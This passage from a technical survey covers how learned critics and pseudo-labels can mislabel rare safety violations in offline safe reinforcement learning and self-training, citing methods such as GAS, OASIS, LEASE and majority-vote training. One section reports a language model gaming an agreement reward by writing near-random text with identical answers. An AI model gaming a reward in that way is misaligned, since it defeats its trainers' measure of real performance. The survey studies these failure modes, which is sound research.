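A state's label is the minimum of its logged cost-to-go and a set of candidates, one for each later state in the episode. Each candidate is the cost logged on the way to that later state plus the critic's estimate of the cost from there. Taking the minimum creates a bias similar to the one described earlier, where a policy picks the lowest estimate among several actions. Here the choice is among points in time, so a longer episode gives a bad underestimate more chances to become the label.

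Suppose the true cost-to-go is 10 at every step, and the critic's errors are independent and normally distributed, with mean zero and a standard deviation of 2. After 10 comparisons the label has fallen by about 3.1 on average, and after 100 by about 5.0.

| Comparisons | Average label | Chance that the label is below 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.2 | 0.6% |
| 10 | 6.9 | 6% |
| 100 | 5.0 | 46% |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 99.8% |

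A critic that would misjudge this collision once in 160 tries therefore labels nearly half of such episodes as within budget after 100 comparisons. The fall slows as the comparisons increase but never reverses.

This effect is weaker when the errors are similar, as with the choice among actions. If the 100 steps fell into ten blocks, each with a single shared error, the average label would be 6.9, the same as with ten independent comparisons. But if the critic underestimates every approach to a glass door by 8, a single comparison is enough.

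### Relabelling for reward and cost together

The mirror rule applies only to cost, but a policy with a budget needs labels for both reward and cost. Relabelling them separately can produce impossible combinations. Suppose the robot can take a fast route with a reward of 10 and a cost of 10, or a slow one with a reward of 4 and a cost of 0. Keeping the highest reward and the lowest cost would give labels of 10 for reward and 0 for cost, which neither route can achieve.

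*Safe Decision Transformer with Learning-based Constraints* (Wang and Zhou, 2025) extends the idea behind QDT to this problem. Its method, CQDT, differs from the mirror rule mainly in that it relabels trajectories using learned value functions and weighs safety against total reward. CQDT outperformed several other methods on benchmarks for offline safe learning.

Considering reward and cost together can help a method avoid impossible labels, but it can't correct cost values that are too low, which make a dangerous route's reward seem to justify its risk. Good benchmark scores don't rule out this problem either. QDT improved the maze scores with the same rule that failed on Walker2D.

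CQDT is also extremely inefficient, according to *GAS* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), because it trains a separate policy for each constraint.

### Taking the labels from the log

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT), which Liu, Guo and colleagues introduced in 2023, also relabels data, but without a critic. Its policy receives a requested total reward and a requested total cost. Operators may ask for a combination that isn't achievable, such as a very high reward at almost no cost. To prepare the policy for this, CDT adds training examples that pair a made-up request of this kind with the safe trajectory that earned the most reward. The trajectory and its cost both come from the log.

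GAS, short for Goal-Assisted Stitching, applies a similar idea to individual steps. It works as follows.

1. For each step, the method adds up the logged rewards and costs over stretches of different lengths that begin there. A good stretch can then be useful even if the episode later went badly.
2. It turns these totals into varied requests. The requested reward is a random number close to the logged one, and the requested cost limit is a random number between the logged cost and the highest cost in the data.
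3. Two learned "goal functions" estimate the best reward that the data supports within the requested limit, and the cost that goes with it.
4. The policy imitates logged actions, giving more weight to those with high rewards and using only cases where the estimated cost is within the limit.

The requested cost limit is never below the logged cost. A stretch that includes a collision with a cost of 10 can show how to meet a limit of 10 or 15, but not 5. The mirror rule could lower that label to 2. A shorter stretch that stops before the collision has a cost of 0, but GAS also records how much time it covers, so the 0 applies only to that many steps.

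GAS also uses the altered numbers only as inputs, and it measures the error of its goal functions against the true logged totals. The goal functions can still be wrong, and a cost estimate that is too low could cause the policy to be trained on a dangerous action. But they learn without bootstrapping, so a bad estimate at one state does not become the target for the state before it.

### Lucky episodes

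Logged totals are accurate records of what happened, but they can still mislead a method that looks for the best outcome. If a reckless manoeuvre succeeded once by luck, taking the maximum would treat that success as the normal result. Liu, Li and colleagues use expectile regression to reduce this problem. It fits an estimate V to outcomes x by minimising

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\,|\alpha - \mathbb{1}(x < V)|\,(x-V)^2\,\big]$$

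The indicator 𝟙 is 1 when the outcome is below the estimate and 0 otherwise, so outcomes above the estimate get a weight of α and those below it get 1 − α. The result is the ordinary average when α is 0.5 and approaches the maximum as α approaches 1.

Suppose a manoeuvre earned a reward of 10 once in 100 attempts and 0 every other time. The average is 0.1 and the maximum is 10. The estimate is about 0.8 when α is 0.9 and 5 when α is 0.99.

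In tests by Liu, Li and colleagues, values of α from 0.6 to 0.9 worked well. At 0.5, GAS lost its ability to stitch and performed much like CDT. At 0.99, it broke the cost limit on the DroneRun task, which they attribute to lucky transitions. So a method can underestimate danger even when all its labels are true, if it gives too much weight to the best outcomes.

### How well GAS performed

Liu, Li and colleagues compared GAS with eight other methods on 12 simulated tasks. They set tight cost limits at 10, 20 and 30% of the highest cost for each task, and loose limits at 70, 80 and 90%. The table shows averages over eight of the tasks, with costs scaled so that 1 is the limit.

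| Limits | Method | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | CDT | 0.67 | 1.12 |
| Tight | GAS | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| Loose | CDT | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| Loose | GAS | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Under tight limits, GAS cut the average cost by 40% with almost no loss of reward. Under loose limits, it used more of the budget and earned more reward. On the other four tasks, its average cost also stayed within the tight limits, but two driving tasks showed a clearer trade-off between cost and reward. CDT had costs of about 2.3 on both, with rewards of 0.71 and 0.72. GAS had lower costs, at 0.62 and 0.74, but also lower rewards, at 0.56 and 0.50.

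Some results were close to the cost limit. On DroneCircle, the average cost under tight limits was 0.96 with a standard deviation of 0.27, so some individual runs almost certainly exceeded the limit. Five seeds per task are also too few to say much about rare failures.

GAS lacks some of the ability that made relabelling attractive. According to Liu, Li and colleagues, it selects better segments from safe data but does not combine safe and unsafe episodes into new safe trajectories. In the warehouse, it could learn from the best safe trips but would learn less from the first half of a trip that ended in an avoidable collision.

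Its protection also depends on the log containing true costs. If a cost model filled in the costs of unrecorded impacts with glass doors, the "logged" totals would include that model's errors.

Another way to limit the spread is to use a critic's estimates as weights. *Boundary-to-Region Supervision for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* describes FAWAC, which uses a learned critic to reduce the influence of unsafe actions during policy training. A wrong weight affects its own action but does not change the labels of earlier steps, although a bootstrapped critic could still spread the error among its own estimates.

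### Labelling generated data

Sometimes the log has too few episodes that are both safe and rewarding for any selection method to work. *OASIS* (Yao, Cen and colleagues, 2024) generates new ones instead. It trains a diffusion model to produce short sequences of states that match a requested reward and cost. A second model infers the action that would lead from each state to the next. Learned reward and cost models then label every step, and a standard offline learner, BCQ with a Lagrange multiplier, trains on the result.

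None of these generated steps has a logged outcome to check against, so every cost label is a model's estimate. But the cost model labels each step separately, so if it gives a collision a cost of 1 when the true cost is 10, the labels of earlier steps don't change. The learner's own cost critic can still spread the error to its estimates for earlier steps when it trains on those labels.

Yao and colleagues tested OASIS on six tasks using "tempting" datasets, in which most episodes earn high rewards but are unsafe. The table compares OASIS with the same learner trained on the original data. Costs are again scaled so that the limit is 1.

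| Task | Cost, original data | Cost, OASIS | Reward, original data | Reward, OASIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BallRun | 1.96 | 0.79 | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| CarRun | 2.31 | 0.02 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| DroneRun | 5.19 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.13 |
| BallCircle | 2.62 | 0.45 | 0.76 | 0.70 |
| CarCircle | 3.25 | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.76 |
| DroneCircle | 3.90 | 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.60 |

The learner exceeded the limit on every task with the original data and on none with the generated data. It usually lost only part of its reward, but on DroneRun it earned very little. The averages cover only three seeds, and the cost on CarCircle had a standard deviation of 0.59, so some runs may have exceeded the limit. The datasets and limits differ from those in the GAS experiments, so we can't tell from the scores which method is better.

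These results show that learned cost labels can be good enough to train a safe policy, at least when the original log contains true costs and many violations for the cost model to learn from. The quality of the generated sequences also mattered. When Yao and colleagues used an older type of generator with the same training data and requests, the resulting policies broke the limit on five of the six tasks.

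They also prove a limit on how far the policy's cost can exceed the budget κ. In simplified form, it is

$$V_c^{\pi} - \kappa \ \le\ \frac{2C_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\,\big(E_{\text{states}} + E_{\text{actions}} + E_{\text{policy}}\big)$$

V is the policy's expected discounted cost, and C_max is the highest possible cost of one step. The three error terms cover the generated states, the inferred actions and the policy's departure from the generated data. If C_max is 10 and the discount factor is 0.99, the multiplier is 2,000. A combined error of 0.01 would then allow V to exceed the budget by 20, which is four times the warehouse budget.

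The formula has no term for errors in the cost labels. The proof assumes that the trained policy stays within a certain distance of the generated data, whatever labels it learns from. Labels that make a dangerous shortcut look safe could pull the policy further from that data. This would increase the last error term, but the formula doesn't predict by how much.

Generating data can also multiply an error caused by missing records. The diffusion model and the cost model learn from the same log. If it contains trips past the glass doors but no record of the impacts, the diffusion model can learn to associate that route with low cost, and the cost model will tend to assign it a low cost too. A request for fast, low-cost trips could then produce thousands of new examples of the robot driving at glass doors, each labelled with a low cost.

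## What does research on pseudo-labels show about learning from one's own mistakes?

So far, a critic's labels have mostly trained a policy. They can also train the critic itself or its replacement, which may then learn the old critic's mistakes. Researchers have studied this mainly with image classifiers and language models, where they can check the pseudo-labels against true ones.

### How confirmation bias works

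Pseudo-labelling starts with a small labelled dataset and a large unlabelled one. A model trains on the labelled examples, predicts labels for the others, and then trains on both. Many versions add a confidence filter, which keeps a predicted label only if the model gives it a high probability.

Suppose the warehouse critic labels episodes "within budget" or "over budget", and the filter keeps any label with a probability of at least 90%. The critic could then reinforce one of its own mistakes as follows (the numbers are invented).

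1. The critic gives a glass-door collision an 80% probability of being within budget. This is wrong, but the filter leaves the episode out.
2. The filter accepts thousands of safe trips through the same aisle. Training on them makes the critic more confident about similar trips, and the probability for the collision rises to 92%.
3. The filter now accepts the collision as a within-budget episode. Training on that label raises the probability to 99%.

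This is confirmation bias. The filter can't undo it, because it checks only the critic's confidence, and the critic has grown more confident in its mistake.

In *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning* (2019), Arazo, Ortego and colleagues studied the effect on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They hid most of the labels and trained a network on the images that were still labeled. After each pass through the data, they relabeled the other images with the network's latest predictions.

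The researchers used soft labels, which are lists of probabilities such as 80% and 20%. Training a network on its own soft label initially changes nothing, because its output already matches the label. But the researchers also added a term that favours confident predictions, to keep the network from getting stuck. The network's certainty about its wrong predictions rose sharply during training, even without a confidence filter.

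Arazo and colleagues tested two remedies. The first, mixup, discourages extreme confidence by training the network on blends of two images with correspondingly blended labels, such as 70% frog and 30% truck. The second guarantees a minimum number of true labels in each batch, the group of examples used for one training update. Without that minimum, a batch of 100 would contain only about one true label when there are 500 in total. The table shows the percentage of validation images the network misclassified.

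| Method | 500 true labels | 4,000 true labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain pseudo-labelling | 52.4 | 11.4 |
| At least 16 true labels per batch | 35.1 | 10.9 |
| Mixup | 32.1 | 7.2 |
| Both | 13.7 | 6.9 |

With 500 labels, each remedy reduced the error, and combining them cut it by almost three-quarters. In a slightly different test, a network trained on only the 500 true labels misclassified 43.6% of images, so plain pseudo-labelling was probably worse than ignoring the unlabelled images.

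More true labels did not always help. Raising the minimum from 16 to 64 per batch increased the error from 13.7% to 19.4%, perhaps because the network was trained on the same few images too often. The same combination of remedies also worked less well with a different architecture, where it left an error of 29.5%. Arazo and colleagues needed further changes to reduce that to 10.9%.

### When correct neighbours outvote a wrong label

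Pseudo-labelling can also correct mistakes. *Theoretical Analysis of Self-Training with Deep Networks on Unlabeled Data* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, 2020) gives conditions under which it will. The model is trained to match the pseudo-labels while giving the same label to neighbouring examples, such as a photograph and a slightly altered copy.

Suppose the critic has labelled 4 shelf collisions as safe, and their 20 neighbours are shelf collisions correctly labelled as dangerous. If the learner must treat neighbours alike, it will correct the 4 mistakes, because calling the whole group dangerous contradicts only 4 labels, while calling it safe contradicts 20.

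Now suppose the critic has labelled 10 glass-door collisions as safe, and their only neighbours are each other. The learner keeps the mistake, because calling the collisions safe contradicts no labels and calling them dangerous contradicts 10.

Wei and colleagues call the property that makes correction possible expansion. It requires every small set of examples in a class to have a much larger neighbourhood within that class. In a formula, every set V that makes up no more than a fraction a of class i must satisfy

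$$P_i(\mathcal{N}(V)) \ \ge\ \min\{c\,P_i(V),\ 1\}$$

Here P_i is the share of the class that a set contains, 𝒩(V) is V together with its neighbours, and c is the expansion factor. The 4 shelf collisions and their neighbours total 24, so c is 6 for that set. The glass-door collisions have no neighbours outside their own group, so c is 1.

The guarantee requires c to be above 3 and the critic to mislabel less than a third of every class. The error of the new model is then at most

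$$\text{Err}_{\text{new}} \ \le\ \frac{2}{c-1}\,\text{Err}_{\text{old}} + \frac{2c}{c-1}\,\mu$$

where μ is the share of examples that a small alteration could carry into another class. If c is 6 and μ is 0, the new error is at most 40% of the old one.

Scattered errors can meet these conditions, because each wrong label tends to have many correct ones around it. A blind spot that covers a whole kind of case violates them, because the nearby examples that could correct it are mislabeled too. Glass doors may also increase μ, because a trip towards an open door looks much like one towards a closed door. The correct "safe" labels on the open-door trips could then reinforce the wrong "safe" labels on the collisions.

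The conditions apply to each class separately, which matters when violations are rare. If a log of 1,000 episodes contains 20 violations and the critic misses 10, it is wrong about only 1% of the episodes but half of the violations, which is above the limit of one-third.

### What the student can copy

Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan (2024), in *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, point out that a model's labelling errors are not random noise. In their setting, a teacher model labels the data for a student, and some inputs simply always get the wrong label. They prove that, under certain conditions, the student's true error in a class is at most

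$$\text{err}(f,\tilde y) + \alpha\Big(1-\tfrac{3}{2}c\Big) + \frac{2\alpha}{1-2\alpha}\,r$$

The first term is how often the student f disagrees with the pseudo-labels ỹ. The teacher's error rate in that class is α, and r is the share of examples where the student's answer changes among close neighbours. The factor c again measures expansion, but on a different scale, and describes how well groups of correctly labelled examples connect to the wrongly labelled ones.

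If r is 0 and the student disagrees with the pseudo-labels as often as those labels are wrong, the limit is below the teacher's error when c is above two-thirds. If the wrong labels have no correct neighbours, c is 0 and the limit rises to twice the teacher's error, so the formula does not guarantee any improvement.

Lang and colleagues tested this on film reviews. Their teacher labelled a review positive if "incredible" appeared more often than "horrible", and negative if "horrible" appeared more often. The student was a simple classifier that used a pretrained language model's representation of the text.

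| True class | Measured c | Teacher's error | Student's error, worst of five runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 4% |
| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 35% |

The student corrected most of the mistakes about negative reviews but made no net improvement on positive ones. If the "over budget" class behaved like the positive reviews, pseudo-labelling would fail on the class where a safety engineer most needs it to work.

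Correction also depends on the teacher's mistakes being hard for the student to copy. Lang and colleagues note that a student that only counts words could learn the "incredible" and "horrible" rule exactly, and would then correct none of the teacher's mistakes. Similarly, a critic that retrains on its own labels with the same inputs and architecture can reproduce every label it gave, including the wrong ones.

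In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) analysed data with an unusual minority group, such as cows photographed in a desert. In their mathematical model, a student with enough pseudo-labels always improves on its teacher if the minority's share is the same in the teacher's and student's data. If the shares differ, the student may fail to do so even with unlimited pseudo-labels.

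Safety data could easily have this mismatch. For example, engineers might stage many glass-door trips for the labelled set even though such trips are rare in the fleet's log. Liu, Dong and Lei found that retraining the student on the examples it was most confident about helped when the mismatch was large. So confidence can be a useful signal, though it fails when the model is confidently wrong.

### Majority votes and collapse

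A language model can produce pseudo-labels for mathematics problems by answering each one several times and taking the most common answer as correct. Training then rewards every attempt that gave that answer.

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) used this method on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model, with 32 answers to each problem. They then tested the model on competition problems it had not trained on. Its best accuracy was about double its starting accuracy on all three training sets, and on two of them it roughly matched the best accuracy from the same training with true answers.

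On the third and hardest set, DAPO, which has about 17,400 problems, accuracy peaked after roughly 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed. The reward for agreement jumped at the same time. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer for almost every problem, which earns the maximum reward because all its attempts at a problem agree.

Shafayat and colleagues found three ways to avoid the collapse.

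- *Fixed labels.* They computed the majority answers once, from the original model, and kept them. Training was much more stable and reached similar accuracy.
- *Early stopping.* They kept 1% of the DAPO problems, with true answers, as a test for when to stop. This preserved nearly all of the peak accuracy.
- *Easier problems.* They trained only on the easiest third of DAPO. The model kept improving through three passes over the data.

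Fixed labels keep errors from growing because the model can no longer increase its reward by changing the labels to match its answers. But they don't correct errors already in the labels, so any blind spot remains. Selecting easy problems could be worse for safety, because it might leave out the unfamiliar situations where the critic most needs better labels.

Later studies traced how the labels get worse. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (2026) reports that the accuracy of the majority answers fell steadily before the model's performance dropped sharply. Removing the wrong pseudo-labels stabilised training, which suggests that they caused the collapse, but finding them requires true labels. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a smaller model that started with almost no correct majority answers on a hard set of problems. Its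 answers became almost unanimous while its accuracy fell to zero.

*Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that the same training reinforces whichever behaviour already dominates, whether safe or harmful.

### Why shared errors do more damage than scattered ones

Majority voting works surprisingly well before it collapses, even though many of its labels are wrong. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain that each training update combines the signals from many problems, and a problem's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's answer to it. If the errors push in unrelated directions, they largely cancel.

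In a training batch for one model, 76 problems had a wrong majority answer. Wilson and colleagues calculated that the update would still make correct answers more likely on 82% of them, because of what the model learned from the other problems.

They also deliberately flipped true labels. Flipping up to 30% of them at random left the expected direction of the update unchanged, but flipping the same share by a common rule, which targeted the longest correct answers and the shortest incorrect ones, destroyed it. Rewards from a learned reward model, which can favour one kind of answer on every problem, also performed measurably worse than true labels.

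In very large batches, the part of the update that points in a wrong direction settles at

$$R = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e}{s_g}\sqrt{\frac{\rho_e}{\rho_g}}$$

times the length of the true update. Here ε is the share of problems with wrong labels, s_e and s_g are the typical sizes of the errors and the true signals, and ρ_e and ρ_g measure how closely each of them align across problems. If the errors have no common direction, ρ_e is 0 and so is R, however many labels are wrong. If they do, a larger batch cannot remove the damage.

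Even R can understate the harm from wrong labels when a danger is rare. Suppose 1% of episodes are glass-door collisions with wrong labels, and the errors are as large and as closely aligned as the true signals. R is then only 0.01, so the average update points in almost exactly the right direction, but the critic may still be wrong about every glass door.

A shared direction may also explain why collapse depends on the amount of data. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, cites an earlier study in which training was stable with 128 problems or fewer but consistently failed with 512 or more. Ding first considers one problem with two possible answers, three attempts and a probability p of giving the first answer. Training changes the model's preference for that answer at a rate proportional to

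$$F = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

This is positive when p is above one-half and negative when p is below one-half. If the first answer is correct but the model gives it only 40% of the time, training makes the model give it even less often.

With many problems, some parameters affect only one problem, while others shift every answer the same way. In Ding's model, the problem-specific changes slow down as the number of problems grows, but the shared change does not. Collapse begins at roughly

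$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\lambda^2 G}$$

problems, where δ is the size of the initial random imbalance and λ is the strength of the shared effect. G is smaller when the model starts out more confident, so a confident model can train on more problems before collapsing. In experiments with a small language-model-like network, removing the shared direction prevented collapse, and restoring it brought collapse back.

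Ding's main analysis assumes that different problems initially favour different answers in equal numbers, but safety labels would start out heavily weighted towards "within budget". A critic that trained itself by majority vote could therefore have a shared push towards calling everything safe from the first step.

### Filtering by confidence and uncertainty

*LEASE* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2024) applies pseudo-labels to a problem closer to safety relabelling. Its reward models learn from only 100 labelled comparisons between pairs of clips. People labelled the comparisons for simulated walking and running tasks, but the labels for simulated robot-hand tasks came from the true reward. A learned simulator then generates more pairs, and the reward models label the better clip in each pair.

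The method keeps a pair only if three reward models give the chosen label an average probability above 0.85 or 0.95, depending on the task, and the standard deviation of their predictions is below 0.05 or 0.08. The reward models then retrain on the original comparisons and the pairs that were kept.

Liu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the reward model's expected loss on new comparisons is at most

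$$\hat{L} + \eta\,\Omega + 4\hat{\mathfrak{R}} + 3\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2(N_l+N_u)}}$$

L̂ is the training loss, and ℜ̂ measures how flexible the reward model is. N_l and N_u are the numbers of original and generated comparisons. The share of wrong pseudo-labels is at most η, and Ω is the largest possible loss on one comparison. Generating more comparisons shrinks the last term but doesn't change ηΩ. The theorem also assumes a value for η, so an engineer can't use it to find out how many labels are wrong.

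Liu and colleagues argue that selecting confident labels keeps Ω from becoming too large. But when a confident label is wrong, the loss against the true label is high, at about 3.0 if the model gives the wrong choice a probability of 95% and 4.6 if it gives 99%. The filter may therefore reduce the number of mistakes while increasing the average loss on those that remain.

On three robot-hand tasks, the filter raised the average accuracy of the pseudo-labels from 85.4% to 87.4%, cutting the error rate by about one-seventh. Filtering by confidence alone gave 86.0%, and filtering by uncertainty alone gave 85.1%. The next table compares the resulting policies on a scale where 100 matches an expert. The policies were trained with one of two standard offline methods, CQL (as in QDT) or IQL.

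| Tasks and learner | 100 labelled comparisons | 100 plus LEASE | 2,000 labelled comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walking and running, CQL | 59.4 | 64.4 | 64.5 |
| Walking and running, IQL | 65.2 | 66.4 | 77.9 |
| Robot hand, CQL | 59.4 | 61.5 | 63.0 |
| Robot hand, IQL | 67.1 | 71.3 | 70.1 |

LEASE improved every average, and in two rows it matched or slightly exceeded the results obtained with 20 times as many labelled comparisons. But about 70% of the gain in the first row came from a single dataset, where scores varied widely across the three training runs. The filter did seem useful, because in two walking and running datasets, reward models trained on unfiltered pseudo-labels were less accurate than those trained without pseudo-labels.

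The filter can't remove a mistake that all three reward models make with high confidence. Suppose each gives a 97% probability that a fast trip ending at a glass door is better than a slow, safe one. The average is 97% and the three predictions are identical, so the pair passes both tests.

*What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) describes a similar filter for majority voting. The method accepts a majority answer only when agreement is strong, and it also uses unlikely answers as examples of what to avoid. This can limit errors from weak majorities, but a strong majority can still be wrong.

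### Rare violations and unequal mistakes

Most of these experiments measured accuracy on images, text or rewards, where no single class was especially rare or dangerous. Arazo and colleagues added a term that encourages the network to predict all classes equally often. In a warehouse where 2% of episodes are violations, that term would push the critic to label half of them "over budget". An engineer could replace the equal split with the true violation rate, but would first have to know that rate.

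Collapse would also be harder to notice in a safety critic. A mathematics model's accuracy falls sharply when it gives the same answer to every problem, but a safety critic that labels every episode "within budget" would still be 98% accurate. Early stopping would need a test set with enough violations to reveal the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues' 1% sample contained about 174 problems. If one episode in 100 contains a glass-door collision, a random sample of 174 episodes has a 17% chance of containing none.

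A confidence filter can increase the share of violations with wrong labels. Suppose a log of 1,000 episodes contains 20 violations, of which 10 are shelf collisions that the critic labels correctly and 10 are glass-door collisions that it confidently labels safe. The filter removes 80 safe episodes and 6 of the shelf collisions because the critic is unsure about them. Overall label accuracy barely changes, from 99.0% to 98.9%, but 10 of the 14 remaining violations have the wrong label, compared with 10 of 20 before.

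The threshold should also reflect how harmful each kind of mistake is. If wrongly accepting a violation is 100 times as bad as discarding a safe episode, the filter should accept a "safe" label only when the probability of a violation is below about 1%. A 95% confidence threshold would allow up to 5%. The stricter threshold would filter out more of the episodes that the critic labels safe with less confidence. But if the critic assigns a glass-door collision only a 0.1% probability of being a violation, the episode passes under either threshold.

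## What happens over many rounds if the judge stays the same?

In majority-vote training, the labels changed along with the model. Many pipelines instead use the same fixed critic, often called a judge or verifier, in every round to choose which of the current model's outputs the next model trains on. A fixed judge can't develop confirmation bias, because it never learns from its own labels, but its original errors affect the data in every round.

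### Retraining without a judge

Repeated retraining can damage a model even without a judge. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, 2024) describes an effect called model collapse, which occurs in models trained on text or images generated by earlier models. The model first loses information about rare cases. Later, its outputs become very similar to each other and bear little resemblance to the original data.

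The main cause is that each round uses a limited number of examples. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is a glass-door collision, and a perfect model of the log generates 1,000 new episodes. There is a 37% chance that none of them contains such a collision. If none does, the next model has no example to learn from, so neither it nor any later model will generate one. Shumailov and colleagues show that if the loop runs for long enough, a case with probability q disappears with probability 1 − q, which here is 99.9%. Models that are too simple for the data and imperfect training methods add further errors.

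Their main experiment used OPT-125m, a small language model, and text from Wikipedia. They measured perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts text better. Training on the real text reduced it from 115 to 34. When later models trained only on text generated by their predecessors, perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points. By the ninth generation, the model responded to a prompt about medieval church towers by listing jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When each round kept a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly.

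Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, examined what happens if each round's data is added to the earlier data instead of replacing it. For linear regression, the expected test error of the nth model is

$$E_{\text{replace}} = A\,n, \qquad E_{\text{accumulate}} = A\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \le \frac{\pi^2}{6}A$$

where A depends on the noise in the labels, the number of inputs and the number of examples per round. By the hundredth model, the error is 100A if the data is replaced but only about 1.6A if it accumulates. When data accumulates, round i supplies only 1/i of the total, so its noise moves the model 1/i as far and adds 1/i² as much squared error.

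Gerstgrasser and colleagues found the same pattern in small language models trained on children's stories. The table shows the test loss (lower is better) of a nine-million-parameter version of GPT-2.

| Data for each new model | First model | Fourth model | Tenth model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the latest generated stories | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| A growing number of the latest generated stories | 1.82 | 2.18 | not reported |
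| Original stories plus all generated ones | 1.82 | 1.74 | not reported |

The second row shows that having more data explains only part of the benefit. The original stories also matter.

Even with accumulation, image models of human faces slowly got worse and stopped generating small details such as glasses. *Context Collapse* (2026) also describes a later proof that as little as 0.1% synthetic data can stop a model from improving as its dataset grows. This is consistent with accumulation keeping the error bounded, because a bounded error doesn't have to shrink.

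These experiments concern generated data, whereas a warehouse robot that keeps driving keeps producing real outcomes, even if nobody labels them correctly. The closest parallel to the experiments in safety training is a method like OASIS, which generates its own episodes.

### Adding a fixed judge

*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) analyses what a judge adds to this process. Each round of the paper's loop has three steps.

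1. The current model generates examples.
2. The judge accepts or rejects each one.
3. A new model trains only on the accepted examples.

Their mathematical analysis uses linear regression, where the task is to learn a list of numbers θ* that relates inputs x to outputs y. The judge has its own approximate idea of θ*, with a centre θ_c and a radius r. It accepts an example if

$$|y - x^{\top}\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

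where σ_c allows for noise. The judge's bias is the distance between θ_c and θ*. A smaller r makes it more selective.

Yi and colleagues divide the new model's expected squared error after one round into three parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat\theta_1-\theta^*\|^2 = \text{synthetic variance} + \text{verification variance} + \|\mathbb{E}[\hat\theta_1]-\theta^*\|^2$$

Synthetic variance comes from generating a limited number of examples and shrinks as that number grows. Verification variance is what remains of the first model's random error, which came from having too little real data. The judge reduces this error by rejecting outputs far from its centre. The last term is the bias the judge introduces by pulling the model towards that centre.

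A somewhat inaccurate judge can therefore still improve a model if it removes more random error than it adds bias. This is most likely when the first model had little real data. Generating more examples can't remove the bias.

Over many rounds, the bias takes over. Yi and colleagues prove that, for a suitable version of the loop,

$$D_{k+1} \le \rho^2 D_k + \frac{\rho\,p\,\sigma^2}{n_k}$$

Here D_k is the expected squared distance between the model after k rounds and the judge's centre θ_c. The number of parameters is p, the noise variance is σ², and n_k is the number of accepted examples per parameter that the next model trains on. The factor ρ is below 1, so each round removes a fixed share of the distance, and the second term adds some back as noise. If the number of accepted examples keeps growing, the noise goes to zero and the model converges to θ_c. The true value θ* does not appear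 in the formula. A more selective judge speeds up convergence but doesn't change the limit.

If the judge is unbiased, the model converges to the truth. If the judge is slightly biased, the model may improve at first and then level off or get worse. If the judge is strongly biased, the model ends up worse than it started.

Simulations with eight parameters matched the theory. In a single round with 100 real and 800 generated examples, filtering helped when the judge's bias was small and hurt when it was large. In a 60-round test, the number of examples per round rose from 100 to 5,500, and the model converged to the biased judge's centre instead of the truth.

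### Why early gains can mislead

A one-dimensional example shows how a loop can improve a model and then spoil it. Suppose the true value is 0, the judge's centre is 1 and the model starts at −2. Each round multiplies the model's distance from the judge by 0.8. Ignoring random noise, the model's value after k rounds is

$$x_k = 1 - 3\times 0.8^k$$

| Round | Model's value | Distance from the truth | Distance from the judge |
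|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2.00 | 2.00 | 3.00 |
| 1 | −1.40 | 1.40 | 2.40 |
| 3 | −0.54 | 0.54 | 1.54 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.98 |
| 6 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The error falls from 2 to about 0.02 by round 5, because the truth happens to lie between the starting point and the judge. It then rises to 0.68 by round 10 and tends towards 1. An engineer who tested the model only up to round 5 would see a 99% reduction in error and might reasonably decide to run the loop longer.

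Early gains therefore do not show that the loop is safe. The model gets closer to the judge in every round, so the judge's own scores can't show when to stop, and finding the best round requires true labels.

The early improvement also depends on where the model starts. If it started at 0.5, between the truth and the judge, its error would grow from the first round.

The same thing could happen to a warehouse cost model that starts out too cautious. Suppose it estimates the cost of a glass-door collision at 16 when the true cost is 10, and the judge's centre is 1. With the same factor of 0.8, the estimate falls to 10.6 after two rounds, which looks like a successful correction. After six rounds it is 4.9, and the collision appears to be within the budget of 5.

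A weak filter is enough to cause this. In the one-dimensional version of Yi and colleagues' model, a factor of 0.8 near the judge's centre corresponds to a filter that accepts everything within about 2.1 standard deviations of that centre. Once the model being trained has reached the centre, this filter rejects only about 4% of its outputs.

Yi and colleagues also prove that when the filter has a limit on only one side, as a safety budget does, the model has no centre to settle at and keeps drifting away from the limit. Suppose a model generates cost figures with an average of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, and the judge rejects every figure above 5. If the standard deviation stays the same and there are plenty of examples, the average falls to 3.7 after one round and 3.2 after five, although the true costs have not changed. Real costs can't fall below 0, so this drift would eventually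 stop, but by then the model might generate almost no dangerous cases.

### Tests on images and news summaries

Yi and colleagues also tested their loop on MNIST, a set of 60,000 handwritten digits. They trained an image generator on only 500 of them. The judge was a second network trained to tell real digits from generated ones. For each digit, they kept the 10% of generated images that the judge rated most realistic.

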